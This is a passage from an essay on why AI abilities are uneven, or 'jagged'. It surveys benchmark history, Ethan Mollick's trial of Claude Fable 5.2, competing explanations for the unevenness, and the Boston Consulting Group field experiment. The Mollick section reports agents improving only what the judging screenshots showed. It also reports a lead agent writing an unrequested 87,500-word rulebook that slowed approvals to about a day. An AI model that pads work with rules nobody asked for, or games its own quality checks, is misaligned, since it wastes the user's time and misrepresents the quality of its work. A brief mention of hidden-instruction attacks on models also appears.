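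Some other scores barely moved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination and 2 out of 5 in Advanced Placement English Literature. In programming contests, GPT-4 was still in the bottom 5% of competitors. It solved 92.0% of GSM8K's grade-school word problems, up from GPT-3.5's 57.1%, but OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data. GPT-4 and its 2024 version, GPT-4o, also did badly on tests that people find easy, such as GAIA and the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles.

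### How GPT-4 got better at chess

A new strength can come from added training data rather than general improvement. Karpathy, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives chess as an example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributes to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to the pretraining set. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign of general progress.

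OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms part of this account. An appendix reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written out move by move, all between players rated 1800 or higher, which is a strong club level. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or state whether GPT-3.5 was also trained on them, so it can't show how much of the gain they caused.

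Willison (2024) notes that by November 2024 no other company's models had shown any skill at chess, although some were about as capable as OpenAI's in other ways. That is what we would expect if chess skill depended on chess data. But newer models did not always play better. In 2023, hobbyists found that one version of GPT-3.5, which continued text instead of chatting, played at a rating of about 1800 and was better than GPT-4. Either that version had also learned from chess games, or later training had weakened GPT-4's play.

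### The first reasoning models

Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard stage of training in 2025, according to a review by Karpathy that Willison (2025) quotes. Scores in science, mathematics and code rose quickly. When GPQA, a graduate-level science test, came out in late 2023, experts with or working toward doctorates in the relevant fields scored 65%, and the best model, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%.

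AI systems also improved at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 two specialized Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42, at the silver-medal standard. Margondai and colleagues point out that experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and that the systems needed days of computing. A year later Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems without a translation or extra time, so the seven extra points in its gold-medal score understate the improvement. The 2025 problems were new, so Gemini could not have memorized the answers.

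Progress outside these fields was less even. The early version of o3 that did so well on ARC-AGI-1 failed nearly all the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Models also still had difficulty reading clocks. VentureBeat names Gemini Deep Think as the model that scored 50.1% on ClockBench, so the same system may have won the Olympiad gold medal and struggled with clocks. Researchers also trained a model on 5,000 artificial images of clocks, but it improved only on familiar designs and still failed when the dials were distorted or the hands were thinner.

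Reasoning models also improved outside mathematics, science and code. Success rates on WebArena, which tests whether an agent can find information and complete tasks on websites, rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026. Accuracy on the GAIA benchmark reached 74.5%. But a program can check the results of both tests, so developers could have used the same kind of training for similar tasks. There are far fewer test results for tasks that have no simple check.

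### From contests to open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of difficult, original math problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI revised the tier between the two tests, so the scores don't come from exactly the same problems, but the revision is very unlikely to explain a difference of more than 90 points.

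Also in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science, and a computer checked the proof. Credit for the method is in dispute. Two months later, 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. They took 30 hours and needed almost no human help, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article. Anthropic's first translation of the proof took 11 days and needed special software and guidance from researchers.

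The table follows six abilities through these years. A dash marks a gap where no comparable score is available.

| Test | People | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (2023–24) | Early reasoning models (December 2024 to July 2025) | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | about 60% | 0% | 5% | 75.7% | above 96% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 65% (experts) | – | 39% | 87.7% | – |
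| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | – | – | – | about 5% | 97.6% (September) |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | – | – | – | 60% | near 100% (early 2026) |
| Assistant tasks (GAIA) | 92% | – | 15% | – | 74.5% (early 2026) |
| Reading clocks (ClockBench) | 90% | – | – | – | about 50% (early 2026) |

Only the grid puzzles have a score for every generation. In the last two rows, the best AI score is below the human one, but both AI scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show that the newest models still have these weaknesses.

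### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November 2026, Ethan Mollick describes several large projects that he gave to Anthropic's new model before its release. Mollick (2026) judged the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still called it jagged, but wrote that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

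Several projects went very well. Mollick asked the model to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked the first time. He also told it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects for equipment sellers, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said the plan would have impressed him coming from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

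A literature project showed the weakness more clearly. Mollick wanted an enjoyable website that recreated a famously difficult course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result himself and with other AI models, and found no major factual errors. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model's confident explanations of poems also didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

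The same thing happened on a larger scale when Mollick had teams of agents build hundreds of small 3D worlds, as 新智元 recounts. After the first 328, he told the system to stop making new ones and polish what it had. The agents decided that each new version had to beat the old one in 12 screenshots, with other agents as judges. Teams soon began improving only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, then added another whenever a new problem appeared. Twelve days later the rulebook, which Mollick had never requested, had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and approving a world took about a day.

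The model also wrote a research paper that, on a first reading, seemed better than Mollick would expect from a second-year doctoral student. It responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and deleted nothing, so the paper grew to 182 pages. Almost every project had agents assigned to find faults, but none checked whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull.

### How much one trial can show

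This is one expert's trial, in which Mollick chose the tasks, judged the results himself and had no human team doing the same projects for comparison. He tests models independently and no AI company funds him, according to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), which removes one source of bias but not these limitations. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) finds the demonstration convincing but reports not trying the tasks because the model was too expensive to use.

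Mollick admits that some of the failures may have been his fault. "Polish" is a vague instruction, and human organizations also write rules that nobody asked for. Someone who knew Mollick's taste might have made a better website on the first try, but a stranger given the same short request might not have.

The trial is also weak evidence that simple errors have disappeared. In the Auden project, critic agents went over every word and fact-checkers compared the claims with the sources, so the model may still have made many simple errors that other agents caught. Mollick's projects also did not include the kind of picture puzzles that people find easy and earlier models failed.

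Karpathy reported a similar weakness seven months earlier, which makes Mollick's main finding more believable. In both men's examples, the models were good at adding material but bad at removing it. Karpathy's coding agents wrote programs that worked but were bloated and full of copied code. A model couldn't simplify a small program for training language models, despite his repeated requests. He suspected that training didn't yet reward taste, or didn't reward it well enough.

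The available measurements of open-ended work are older, but they partly support Mollick's view that AI often reaches an expert's standard on a single piece of work. For GDPval, OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare AI and human results without knowing which was which. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the tasks, about three times the rate of the previous year's models. But the professionals didn't agree very closely with one another, which shows how hard it is to measure quality when there is no single right answer.

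AI agents did worse on longer tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks by themselves. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business, every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and never recovered.

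Those results come from 2024 and 2025 models. Fable 5.2's agents worked for many days without breaking down in this way, and their main failure was that the work kept growing. That looks like progress on long tasks, but Mollick's projects and the earlier tests differ too much to compare directly. A better test would give models from several generations the same long projects and have professionals grade the results blind.

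### Three changes that people confuse

Suppose a model scores 60 in mathematics and 20 in reading clocks. If its successor scores 90 and 50, the frontier has moved outward on both skills, but the gap is still 40 points. If the successor scores 90 and 80, the gap has also narrowed to 10. If that same successor scores only 40 at editing its own work, it has a large gap in a different place. We can't tell whether this weakness is new unless someone tested the first model's editing too.

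The record strongly supports the first change. Every row of the table with more than one score shows an increase, usually a large one. The exceptions, such as GPT-4's AMC 10 result and its unchanged essay-writing score, were mostly temporary or come from tests that nobody repeated. Mollick's impressions match this pattern. In June, he found the first Claude Fable better than earlier models "across the board on every task" (*What it feels like to work with Mythos*, 2026). By September, he thought GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work if people guided them properly (*The Overhang*, 2026).

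Whether the gaps have narrowed depends on how we count ability above the human level. Some wide gaps have closed. GPT-4 was good at grade-school mathematics while GPT-4o failed nearly all the grid puzzles, and the best models now do well at both. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to almost 100% within a year, and Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index fell between two versions of Gemini. But part of this narrowing may come from the tests' maximum scores, which hide how far a model surpasses people. In mathematics, AI went from scoring about as well as a guesser on a school contest to solving a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. If we count such achievements in full, a system that could solve that problem but couldn't read a clock would be far more uneven than one that was bad at both.

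The visible weaknesses have changed. In 2020 the obvious ones were long sums and spelling words backward, and in 2023 they were contest mathematics and simple puzzles. By early 2026 they included reading clocks and completing long tasks, and that November Mollick's complaints were about taste and judgment. His use of the term "Jagged AGI" also shifted. In an April 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick applied it to o3 and Gemini 2.5 because they were so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them.

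Some of the weaknesses that seem new are probably old ones that became visible as models improved. GPT-3 was surely no better than Fable 5.2 at judging when a research paper was too long, but it couldn't write one, so the weakness didn't show. GPT-4's mediocre essay scores suggest that judgment in writing was already a problem in 2023, when false facts and failed puzzles attracted more attention. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) argues that fixing one limiting weakness can suddenly make a model capable of whole new categories of tasks. People then try harder projects and discover what else the model does badly.

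Some of the apparent movement comes from the choice of tests. Stanford HAI found that models now take only months to master tests that were meant to last for years, and researchers then replace those tests with tasks that the newest models still fail. Current tests therefore no longer show the abilities that models have mastered, and there will nearly always be one on which AI looks weak. High scores are also hard to compare. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, have errors in their official answers. They also cite evidence that leaked solutions and weak checks raised scores on SWE-bench. A model whose score rises from 94% to 98% on such a test may have become more capable or may have learned the test's wrong answers.

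## Why ability does not follow human difficulty, and whether that will last

The evolutionary argument behind Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that human difficulty is a good guide to machine ability, but it doesn't predict which tasks a language model will fail. More specific explanations start from how developers build and train the model. They concern the text it learns from, the form in which it receives a question, the rewards in its training, the mental work that people leave out of their writing, and the developers' priorities. More than one of these may contribute to a single failure, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies and lead to different forecasts.

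### Common and rare tasks in text

A language model learns by predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that it should therefore do best on tasks and answers that are common in text, even when how common they are shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that mostly follow a fixed rule. For example, a shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". A person who can undo shifts of one and three can also undo a shift of two.

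GPT-4 failed at most shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, even when the prompt gave the size of the shift and an example. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Of the 25 possible shifts, it scored below 3% on 22 and at least 50% on 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common shifts in web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

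The answer's wording mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the original was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is in general. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero and commonness wouldn't matter. But if it applies the cipher only roughly, the right sentence might fit just ten times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is also 50 times as common, the model will favor it by five to one. Some of GPT-4's errors look like this. When the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", coded with a shift of 12,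 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in web text. Lists of numbers provide a control, because ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending, so it had no general problem with working backward.

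Reasoning models reduced the effect without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 had formed a word from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version, and gaps reappeared when the researchers made other tasks harder. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Stronger models released since then may make these errors only on harder problems, or not at all.

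Frequency doesn't explain every result. A cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. Children all over the world learn how to multiply, but the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that even leading models failed to multiply four-digit numbers. Frequency could still explain this failure if what matters is how often each individual problem appears, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. But AI has also solved mathematical problems whose solutions had never appeared in any text. Frequency can explain those successes only if it means the frequency of useful methods and patterns, which is much harder to count than cipher shifts.

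### A model that solves only the hard puzzles

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) showed how training data alone can produce a jagged frontier. Bhatia trained a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

The model's vocabulary had 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a period to mark the end. Each training "sentence" began with 16 tokens describing the starting board and then listed the tiles to move, in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards and had a conventional algorithm solve them. The model used the same kind of network as ChatGPT and learned only to predict the next token in these solutions.

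The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test puzzles, it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It found a different solution to two of the other four and failed to solve the remaining two. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had seen a million.

Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then output a move for a tile that couldn't slide. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

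Easy boards are extremely rare among random ones. Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million takes 20 or fewer. A training set of a million random boards therefore has roughly a 72% chance of containing no board that easy.

Nearly solved boards had nevertheless appeared a million times in the model's training data, because every training solution passes through one just before the end. But they had almost never appeared at the start of a sentence. The model had learned how the algorithm's solutions usually begin, so it made mistakes when the right solution was one move long or had no moves at all. How the tiles reached their positions makes no difference to a person who understands the goal.

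The experiment rules out several other explanations for this failure. Each tile had its own token, so no information was lost in the input format, and the training involved no rewards. If the missing boards are the cause, adding easy ones to the training set should fix the failure. The experiment can't show how much of the unevenness in large models has the same cause. Those models learn from a vast range of text that includes plenty of easy sums and simple sentences. But people seldom write down what is obvious to them, so some of the easiest questions may be as rare in text as nearly solved boards were in Bhatia's data.

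### Letters and images that the model can't fully see

Tokens can hide the letters of a word and lose fine detail in a picture, such as the exact angle of a clock hand. These failures occur before the model does any reasoning. Rabe and colleagues roughly doubled their small model's letter-counting accuracy by giving it extra spelling information, and image-analysis tools helped models a great deal on ActiveVision's picture puzzles.

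Language models can learn how words are spelled even though they read text as tokens rather than letters. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, it got 99.9% right. It had learned the spellings but didn't always use them. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in a string but also answered 30 for a string of 29. Tokens don't obviously explain why the second count should be harder, but frequency does, because 30 appears in text much more often than 29.

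Better input may also fix only the first of several problems. The screenwriter John August tried to get OpenAI's coding agent Codex to solve a jigsaw puzzle from a photograph. It did badly, and according to its output, it couldn't separate the pieces from the background and shadows. August photographed them again on a clean, labeled grid. Codex then traced much better outlines but still did badly at fitting the pieces together. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why trying a sharper picture doesn't fully test whether poor input caused the failure. Input format also can't explain mistakes on questions such as whether to walk to the car wash, because no information is lost when the question is turned into tokens.

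### Tasks that a program can grade

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model a huge amount of practice, but only on tasks that a program can grade. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, used this in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, to explain why AI was improving so quickly at mathematics and code. She contrasted them with arranging summer camps for several children, where a parent has to weigh dates, reviews, prices and which friends are going where. This doesn't take great intellect, but it would be hard to write a program that scores the result.

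Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more jagged by pushing them toward specific goals, while more varied pretraining data may make them less jagged. A developer could test both hypotheses by using the researchers' index to measure the same model before and after each stage of training.

By November 2026, some researchers saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to check. In their own project, CRUX, leading agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

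That result is good evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing. Showing that would require results from at least two generations of models on both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models, which would help. The scales also differ, since a program awards a point for a correct answer while a reviewer compares a paper with the best work in the field. Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2 had a similar result to theirs, in that the model's main weaknesses were in taste and judgment, which are hard to grade automatically.

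Verifiability leaves two important facts unexplained. Models did badly at letter counting and clock reading for years, though both are about as easy to check as any task, and a few lines of code can generate endless examples with known answers. And in 2020, long before training with checkable rewards became standard, GPT-3 could write news articles that readers couldn't tell from human ones, though no program can reliably grade an article. A checkable reward makes rapid improvement possible, but developers still have to train on it, and pretraining can produce great skill without it.

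### Mental work that leaves no record

Mineault and colleagues attribute the problem to what human data leaves out. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from behavior alone, including monitoring one's own performance, switching strategies, learning throughout life and understanding other people's feelings. A published proof, for example, rarely includes the dead ends, the mathematician's suspicion of a step, or the decision to try something else, so training on proofs gives a model little information about how they were found.

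A follow-up to their chess experiment fits this account. After models had built practice apps with illegal positions, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Code repeated feedback, hoping it would change its approach. It kept composing positions in the same way and did not notice the weakness and work around it, although it could have checked each position with a chess library that the program had already loaded.

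Other results suggest that models often have knowledge they don't use. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes older models that could state the right method when asked, but didn't apply it when given only the problem. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to work out the structure of an unfamiliar space from a series of steps through it, then use that structure in a new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than many open models, especially when the space was a line, but neither fully solved the task.

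Writing the answer before the reasoning can also prevent a model from checking itself. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes some car wash failures to instructions to state the conclusion first. The model then answers "walk" before it has written the reasoning that might have led to "drive", and the text that follows tends to justify that answer.

Mineault and colleagues also look for missing self-correction in METR's data on long tasks. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, the task length it could complete 80% of the time would be about 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the length it could complete half the time. They estimate that this ratio has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and is about 0.04 for people. A smaller ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Their curves imply that if tasks were ten times as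 long as the length each could complete 80% of the time, an agent with a constant risk would succeed 11% of the time, a recent model 34% and a person 60%. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, the task length that models could complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the shape of the curve hardly changed.

They take the slower decline for people as a sign that people recover from their mistakes. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but its support is fairly thin. As with METR's curve in general, a mixture of easy and impossible tasks can produce the same shape without any recovery. The human data also pool many people, including some who knew the job and some who would never have finished. And the human curve depends on two rough points, success of about 50% at 90 minutes and about 20% at 16 hours.

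Mollick calls memory a major source of jaggedness, because a model doesn't permanently learn from new tasks. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage supports this. However, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, so software around the model can supply at least some of what it lacks. Missing processes are also a poor explanation for failures on very short tasks. Shifting letters by two places requires neither memory nor a change of strategy, and a model that could shift them by three presumably had both anyway.

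### What developers choose to improve

Companies decide which data to buy, which tasks to train their models on and which scores to publish. GPT-4's skill at chess is the clearest example of a strength that came from such a choice. Mollick argues that AI companies concentrate on whatever most obviously holds their systems back. His example is mathematics, which improved rapidly once it became a barrier. He calls this kind of problem a "reverse salient", a term the historian Thomas Hughes used in his work on electrical systems for the one problem that delays a whole system.

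The tests that companies cite when they launch a model give some idea of their priorities. Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of them measured abilities such as planning and logical reasoning, where AI had already made partial progress. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires flexible thinking, and a customer service test that involves understanding the customer. This evidence is indirect, because a launch document isn't a list of what a company trained on. It also relies on a language model to sort the benchmarks.

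Deciding to fix a weakness isn't always enough. Companies have strong reasons to stop attackers who trick their models, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. Toner noted in 2025 that tricking models was getting harder but was still quite possible for anyone willing to put in the effort. Developers' choices best explain why some fixable weaknesses last for years while others disappear in months.

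### What each cause predicts

The causes make different predictions about the same weakness. The table applies them to reading clocks.

| Cause | A weakness should shrink when | If this explains the errors with clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training data | developers add examples of the rare cases | errors should be concentrated on unusual dials and hands |
| Lost in the input | the model receives finer detail | a larger picture of the same clock should help |
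| No practice with rewards | developers use a program to grade attempts | practice on generated clocks should help, including on new designs |
| Missing process | the model has memory or a way to check itself | drawing the answer and comparing it with the picture should help |
| Low priority | a company decides that the weakness matters | scores should jump soon after a company starts testing clocks |

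The model that researchers trained on artificial clocks improved only on familiar designs, as we would expect if unusual clocks were too rare in its training. This result is also some evidence that a loss of detail isn't the whole explanation, since the model could evidently get the time from some pictures. It doesn't rule out the other causes, and a model trained with rewards might have generalized better.

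These explanations also lead to different forecasts. If rare data is the main cause, weaknesses will be limited to increasingly unusual cases but won't quite disappear. If the cause is a missing process such as memory, a single advance could improve hundreds of tasks at once. If the cause is training on checkable rewards, the gap between tasks with checkable answers and other tasks will widen, at least until someone finds a good way to grade the others. If companies' priorities matter most, the remaining weaknesses will be those that cost companies little, regardless of how difficult the tasks are.

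### The case that it will fade

The simplest argument that the frontier will become smoother is that developers know about most of these causes and are working on them. They can add missing data, give models more detailed images and build better memory. Many gaps that looked fundamental have closed, including those on all three generations of ARC puzzles and games.

A more ambitious argument is that AI will fix its own weaknesses. Toner describes, but doesn't endorse, a version in which AI systems that can do AI research will find whatever they are bad at and use training to correct it. Morris and colleagues hold a different view, but they accept that jaggedness may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could remove its remaining deficits by directing its own learning.

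Toner's main example of the smooth view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The chart treats ability as one quantity that passes human milestones in order. But GPT-4 passed a bar exam and did only about as well as random guessing on a tenth-grade mathematics contest, so the labels were misleading even for the models already on the chart.

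Self-repair depends on knowing when a repair has worked, not on that chart. This is easy for tasks involving letters and clocks, and many fixes would need only routine work such as generating data and running more training. For judgment and taste, the system would need a measure of success that it couldn't meet without improving. When Mollick's agents set their own standard for improving 3D worlds, they soon began polishing only what the comparison screenshots showed. The papers that CRUX's reviewers rejected also suggest that self-directed research was not yet reliable in 2026. Better systems may not have the same trouble.

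### The case that it will last

Morris and colleagues conclude that the frontier "is, and will likely remain, jagged". They describe unevenness as a structural property of current methods, but the findings they cite for this concern blind spots in neural networks and abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, not whether gaps with people persist. The more persuasive argument is that human abilities come from bodies, evolution and upbringing, while AI's come from text, rewards and commercial demand, so the two are very unlikely to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

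Toner also points to the setting of the work. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's input, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown has to use several awkward websites, recognize outdated guidance, and know whom to call for an exception. Some work involves opponents who are trying to make the AI fail, and some is physical. Robots can already mix and test certain new materials by themselves, but Toner's husband, a chemist, spends much of his time building parts, finding out why they don't quite work, and building others.

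Some of these differences are in how useful AI is rather than how able it is. A brilliant new employee wouldn't know whom to call at Georgetown either, but would find out within a few months. The underlying difference is therefore in learning on the job.

In December 2025, Mollick predicted that progress would come in sudden jumps as companies fixed one weakness after another, with each advance leaving other tasks that still needed people. He thought memory might prove harder to solve than researchers expected. If so, AI could become superhuman in many areas but never be able to do everything people do. The memory features that helped GPT-6 Astra suggest that partial solutions to the memory problem arrived fairly soon after his forecast.

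### Uneven, or worse than people

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether AI is uneven with whether people are still better than it at some tasks. A system can be uneven and still be better than people at everything. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a system that is one standard deviation below the average person on one task and one above on another has a jaggedness index of 1. A system that is one above on the first task and three above on the second also has an index of 1, but it is better than the average person at both.

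The writer Tomas Pueyo, whose argument Mollick discusses, reasons that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is expanding, so he expects AI to surpass people even at the tasks where it is relatively weak. Toner points out that AI could stay jagged and still eventually surpass people at most or all things. Their long-run views needn't conflict, but they differ over how much attention the transition deserves, because Toner thinks the order in which abilities arrive, and the delays between them, will matter a great deal.

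The evidence that AI's abilities will stay uneven is stronger than the evidence that people will always be better at something. AI and human abilities have different origins, which is a reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but not a reason to expect AI to stay below the human level at any particular task. To show that it will, one would have to name an obstacle that further development won't remove, and developers are trying to remove all the obstacles proposed so far (memory, context, and tasks without an answer key).

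### Observations that would decide it

A falling jaggedness index wouldn't show whether unevenness is permanent. With the limit *C* set at 3, a system that is 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 above on another scores 3 on both, so its index is zero. Measuring unevenness beyond the human range would require tests without a maximum score, such as measuring the largest project of each kind that a system can finish.

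It is easier to check whether people still outperform AI on some tasks. ARC Prize already searches for tasks that people pass and models fail, and testers could also record how long each search takes. If searches take longer with every generation of models until skilled testers give up, AI has probably caught up on the tasks where it was weaker than people. But if testers can always find a new failure within an afternoon, the weaknesses have only shifted to other tasks.

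To test whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is changing, researchers could give several generations of models the same projects and have both a program and blinded experts grade the results. The gap is growing if, relative to human performance on each measure, the program's scores rise faster than the experts' ratings. It would be shrinking if the share of the agents' papers that reviewers accept rose about as fast as models once mastered contest mathematics.

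An experiment could test whether AI can repair its own weaknesses. AI agents would receive a model and a training budget, but no list of the model's faults. Outsiders would keep private tests of many abilities, including some that only people can judge. If the agents found and removed weaknesses that nobody had pointed out, without creating new ones, the case that the jagged frontier is temporary would become much stronger. If they improved only the abilities they could score themselves, the unevenness would probably persist even when AI does most of the research.

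## Field experiments with professionals using AI

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself, but at work a person decides which tasks to give it and whether to accept its answers. A model that is right 70% of the time can help someone who notices its mistakes, and harm someone who accepts a wrong answer on a task they would have got right alone. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't also fails to isolate its effect, because the users may have been more skilled or ambitious to begin with. In a randomized experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets AI, so the groups are similar on average in every other respect. A difference in results that is too large to be luck must then come from the AI.

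### Consultants at Boston Consulting Group

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final version of their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in March 2026. The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Of these, 385 developed a new product and 373 worked on a business case.

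Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One had no AI, another had GPT-4 (the April 2023 version) in a chat tool, and the third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Effort counted toward annual bonuses, and the firm told supervisors about the top 20%.

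The product group had to invent a shoe for a neglected market or sport. This involved 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

The business-case group advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

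| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product tasks** | | | |
| Average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| **Business case** | | | |
| Right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more on average, worked 25.1% faster and scored about 32% higher for quality. On the business case, they were right 19 percentage points less often. At least 14 in every 100 consultants with only GPT-4, and at least 24 in every 100 who also had training, got the case wrong but would have got it right without AI.

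The last row of the table gives a reason to be cautious about the quality scores. Graders who didn't know the right answer to the business case rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. From these ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that AI improved the work. The shoe tasks have no right answer, so some of the gain there may also come from persuasive writing. To check this, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had design students with footwear experience regrade the work, and the gains were larger, at 36% and 39%. But when designers rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 12% and 14%, so AI seems to have improved the ideas less than the work as a whole.

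### Prior skill and training

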